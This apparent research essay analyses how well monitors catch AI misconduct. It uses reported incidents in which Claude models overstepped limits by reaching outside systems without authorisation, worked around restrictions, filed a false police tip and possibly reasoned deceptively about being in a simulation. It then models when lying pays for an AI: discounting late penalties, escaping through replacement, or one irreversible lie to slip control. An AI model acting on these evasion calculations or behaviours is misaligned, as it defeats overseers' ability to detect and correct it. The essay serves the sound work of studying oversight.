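Anthropic described the case in its October 9 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other unintended actions on real websites, some run by government agencies. It had reviewed its models' past actions in tests and in everyday work inside the company. It judged the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also notified the agencies involved and, as Fortune reports, said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

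An earlier search shows in more detail how cases get missed. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. The prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the stored records of what a model wrote and did. The search mistakenly left out some transcripts, and Anthropic noticed the omission in August while gathering records for METR. The omitted transcripts contained a fourth incident, which dated from January.

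It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (about 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and the January incident stayed hidden because nobody had searched the right records, so neither delay is evidence that a capable AI outwitted its overseers. A wider capability gap between the two would add to these failures of coverage.

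Anthropic has since tried to catch such behaviour as it happens. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### Separating lies from errors and recklessness

Few of these cases were clearly lies. Anthropic classes most of the behaviour in its October report as "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. A model can disobey in this way without lying. The police tip did make a false statement, since the model was inventing example tasks and had no information about a murder. But it may have treated the form as an exercise that nobody would read, and we can't call the tip a lie without knowing what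 the model believed.

Anthropic found two faults in the security incidents: recklessness, which is a willingness to risk harm to finish a task, and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, almost without question, that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research model tested whether its surroundings were real, wrongly concluded that they were not, and stopped when it realised its mistake.

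Claude Mythos 5 is the hardest to classify. It kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. In July, Anthropic accepted these statements as a sign of what the model believed. In September it withdrew that conclusion, after several further tests:

- When researchers reran the model from points in the middle of the task with clearer evidence that the setting was real, it acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.
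- Other copies of Mythos 5 saw the same outputs from the outside systems, one at a time and without the earlier conversation. They were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.
- In follow-up questioning, the model was more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

The last result comes closest to evidence of lying, because a sincere answer shouldn't depend on who will read it. But the model's answers were inconsistent in general, and its activations were only weak evidence that it expressed more confidence than it had internally. A person who badly wants to finish a job can talk themselves into believing something false, and Anthropic's evidence doesn't rule out that the model did something similar.

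A model's self-deception can be as damaging to its overseer as a lie. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them, too, to conclude that the setting was a simulation. If the model believed what it wrote, a lie detector would have had no lie to detect.

Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four incidents. This is reassuring about those incidents, but a search is more likely to find misconduct that a model didn't conceal, so the caught cases would look much the same whether concealed ones were common or absent.

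### Estimating p when the misses are invisible

One way to estimate a monitor's detection rate is to plant known cases in the material it checks and count how many it flags. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. According to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), monitors caught more than 80% of misbehaviour in artificial scenarios.

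Planting more cases gives a more precise estimate of a monitor's detection rate. If a monitor flags 8 out of 10, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from 44% to 97%. Ignoring false alarms, the smallest penalty that would deter lying could then be anywhere from 3% to 125% of the gain from lying. If the monitor flags 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%.

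An overseer cannot make up for planting the wrong kind of case by planting more of them, and a more capable AI may tell lies that the overseer never thought to plant. Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that looked real in some ways and fake in others and could not be solved within the rules, and it saw no warning of misconduct this severe in its checks before release.

Replaying real incidents avoids some of this, since the models produced the behaviour themselves. Anthropic's new offline monitors caught two of the three incidents it studied in depth, and its new live monitors caught such behaviour reliably. But three incidents are very few, and people had already found all of them.

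A second team can repeat the review without knowing what the first team found. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. Suppose the first team finds a cases, the second finds b, and m of these are the same. If the searches are independent, the first team's detection rate is about m/b and the total number of cases is about

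ab/m.

Say the first team finds 40 lies, the second finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The first team found 24 of the second team's 30, so its detection rate is about 80%, and the estimated total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. Together the teams have found 46 different lies, so about four are still hidden.

Blind spots shared by both teams make this estimate wrong, and the error doesn't show in their lists. If there were another 50 lies that neither team could have recognised, the two lists would be the same, but the true total would be 100 and the first team's detection rate 40%.

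Anthropic's two searches were not independent, because Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it ran the wide search, and it used AI in both. The formula can therefore mislead here. The narrow search found three incidents and the wide one found four, including the same three, so the formula gives a total of four, with none left to find. METR has agreed to investigate the incidents separately, initially for eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period in which they occurred. A search by people with different tools and assumptions is a much better second sample for the formula.

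### Searching old records with stronger models

A laboratory that keeps its transcripts can search them again whenever it has a better model. Each new search also tests the old monitor. If a later review finds 40 lies in last year's records and the monitor flagged 10 of them at the time, the monitor caught at most about 25% of that year's lies. The true rate is lower if the review missed some too.

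Repeated searches can raise the eventual chance of being caught well above the initial one. Let p₀ be the chance that the overseer catches a lie at once, and let r₁, r₂ and so on be the chance that each later search finds a lie that is still hidden. After n searches, the eventual detection probability is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − rₙ).

Suppose the overseer catches 5% of lies at once, and three yearly searches with successively stronger models find 15%, 30% and then 50% of the lies still hidden. The chance that a lie is eventually caught is then about 72%. An AI could be far more capable than its current overseer and still risk being caught by a stronger one within three years.

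This works only if the records contain the evidence. Anthropic's wide search could discard 98% of its transcripts because internet access leaves recognisable traces, such as web addresses. Lies leave no such marker, so a search for them would have to cover far more of the transcripts. Even among 9.2 million transcripts, a reviewer that wrongly flagged one in a thousand would produce 9,200 false alarms. A later model also can't recover a motive that the AI never wrote down. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. If so, the records that laboratories store now may be more informative than those they store in a few years.

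### Penalties that arrive late

A high eventual p deters an AI only if the AI cares about a penalty that comes years later. In the meantime, it keeps the gain from the lie. With the earlier figures of 10 for the gain and 90 for the penalty, lying brings 9.5 on average before any penalty, assuming the AI loses the gain only if the overseer catches the lie at once. The table shows the expected penalty if the AI gives a loss less weight for each year it is delayed.

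| Weight the AI gives a penalty one year away, compared with one now | Expected penalty | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64.6 | No |
| 50% | 19.5 | No |
| 20% | 8.1 | Yes |
| 0% | 4.5 | Yes |

In every row, the overseer eventually catches 72% of lies. An AI that halves the weight of a penalty for each year of delay stays honest, but one that cuts it by four fifths each year does better by lying. Later searches do not deter an AI that ignores the future.

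An AI that cares about the future as much as the present may still escape the penalty. If it has an 80% chance each year of getting beyond the overseer's reach, its expected penalty is the same as in the 20% row. It could get beyond reach simply by being replaced, since developers replace their models often and retraining or withdrawal doesn't threaten a model that is already out of use. When Anthropic found the incident from January, later models had already overtaken the one responsible, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

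A developer that finds an old lie could instead penalize the model's successors by changing how it trains them. That may make them more honest, but it deters the original model only if that model cares what its successors are like. If a lie earned a high score during training, the score has already shaped the model by the time anyone finds the lie, and the developer has to undo the effect or train again from an earlier version.

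Late detection also doesn't help if the harm is permanent. Anthropic's *Risk Report* treats reversible and irreversible threats separately, and a search of last year's records can lead to a remedy only for the reversible ones. An AI planning a single lie that would put it permanently beyond control has to consider only the checks that could catch it before the plan succeeds. The relevant p for that lie in the example is 5%.
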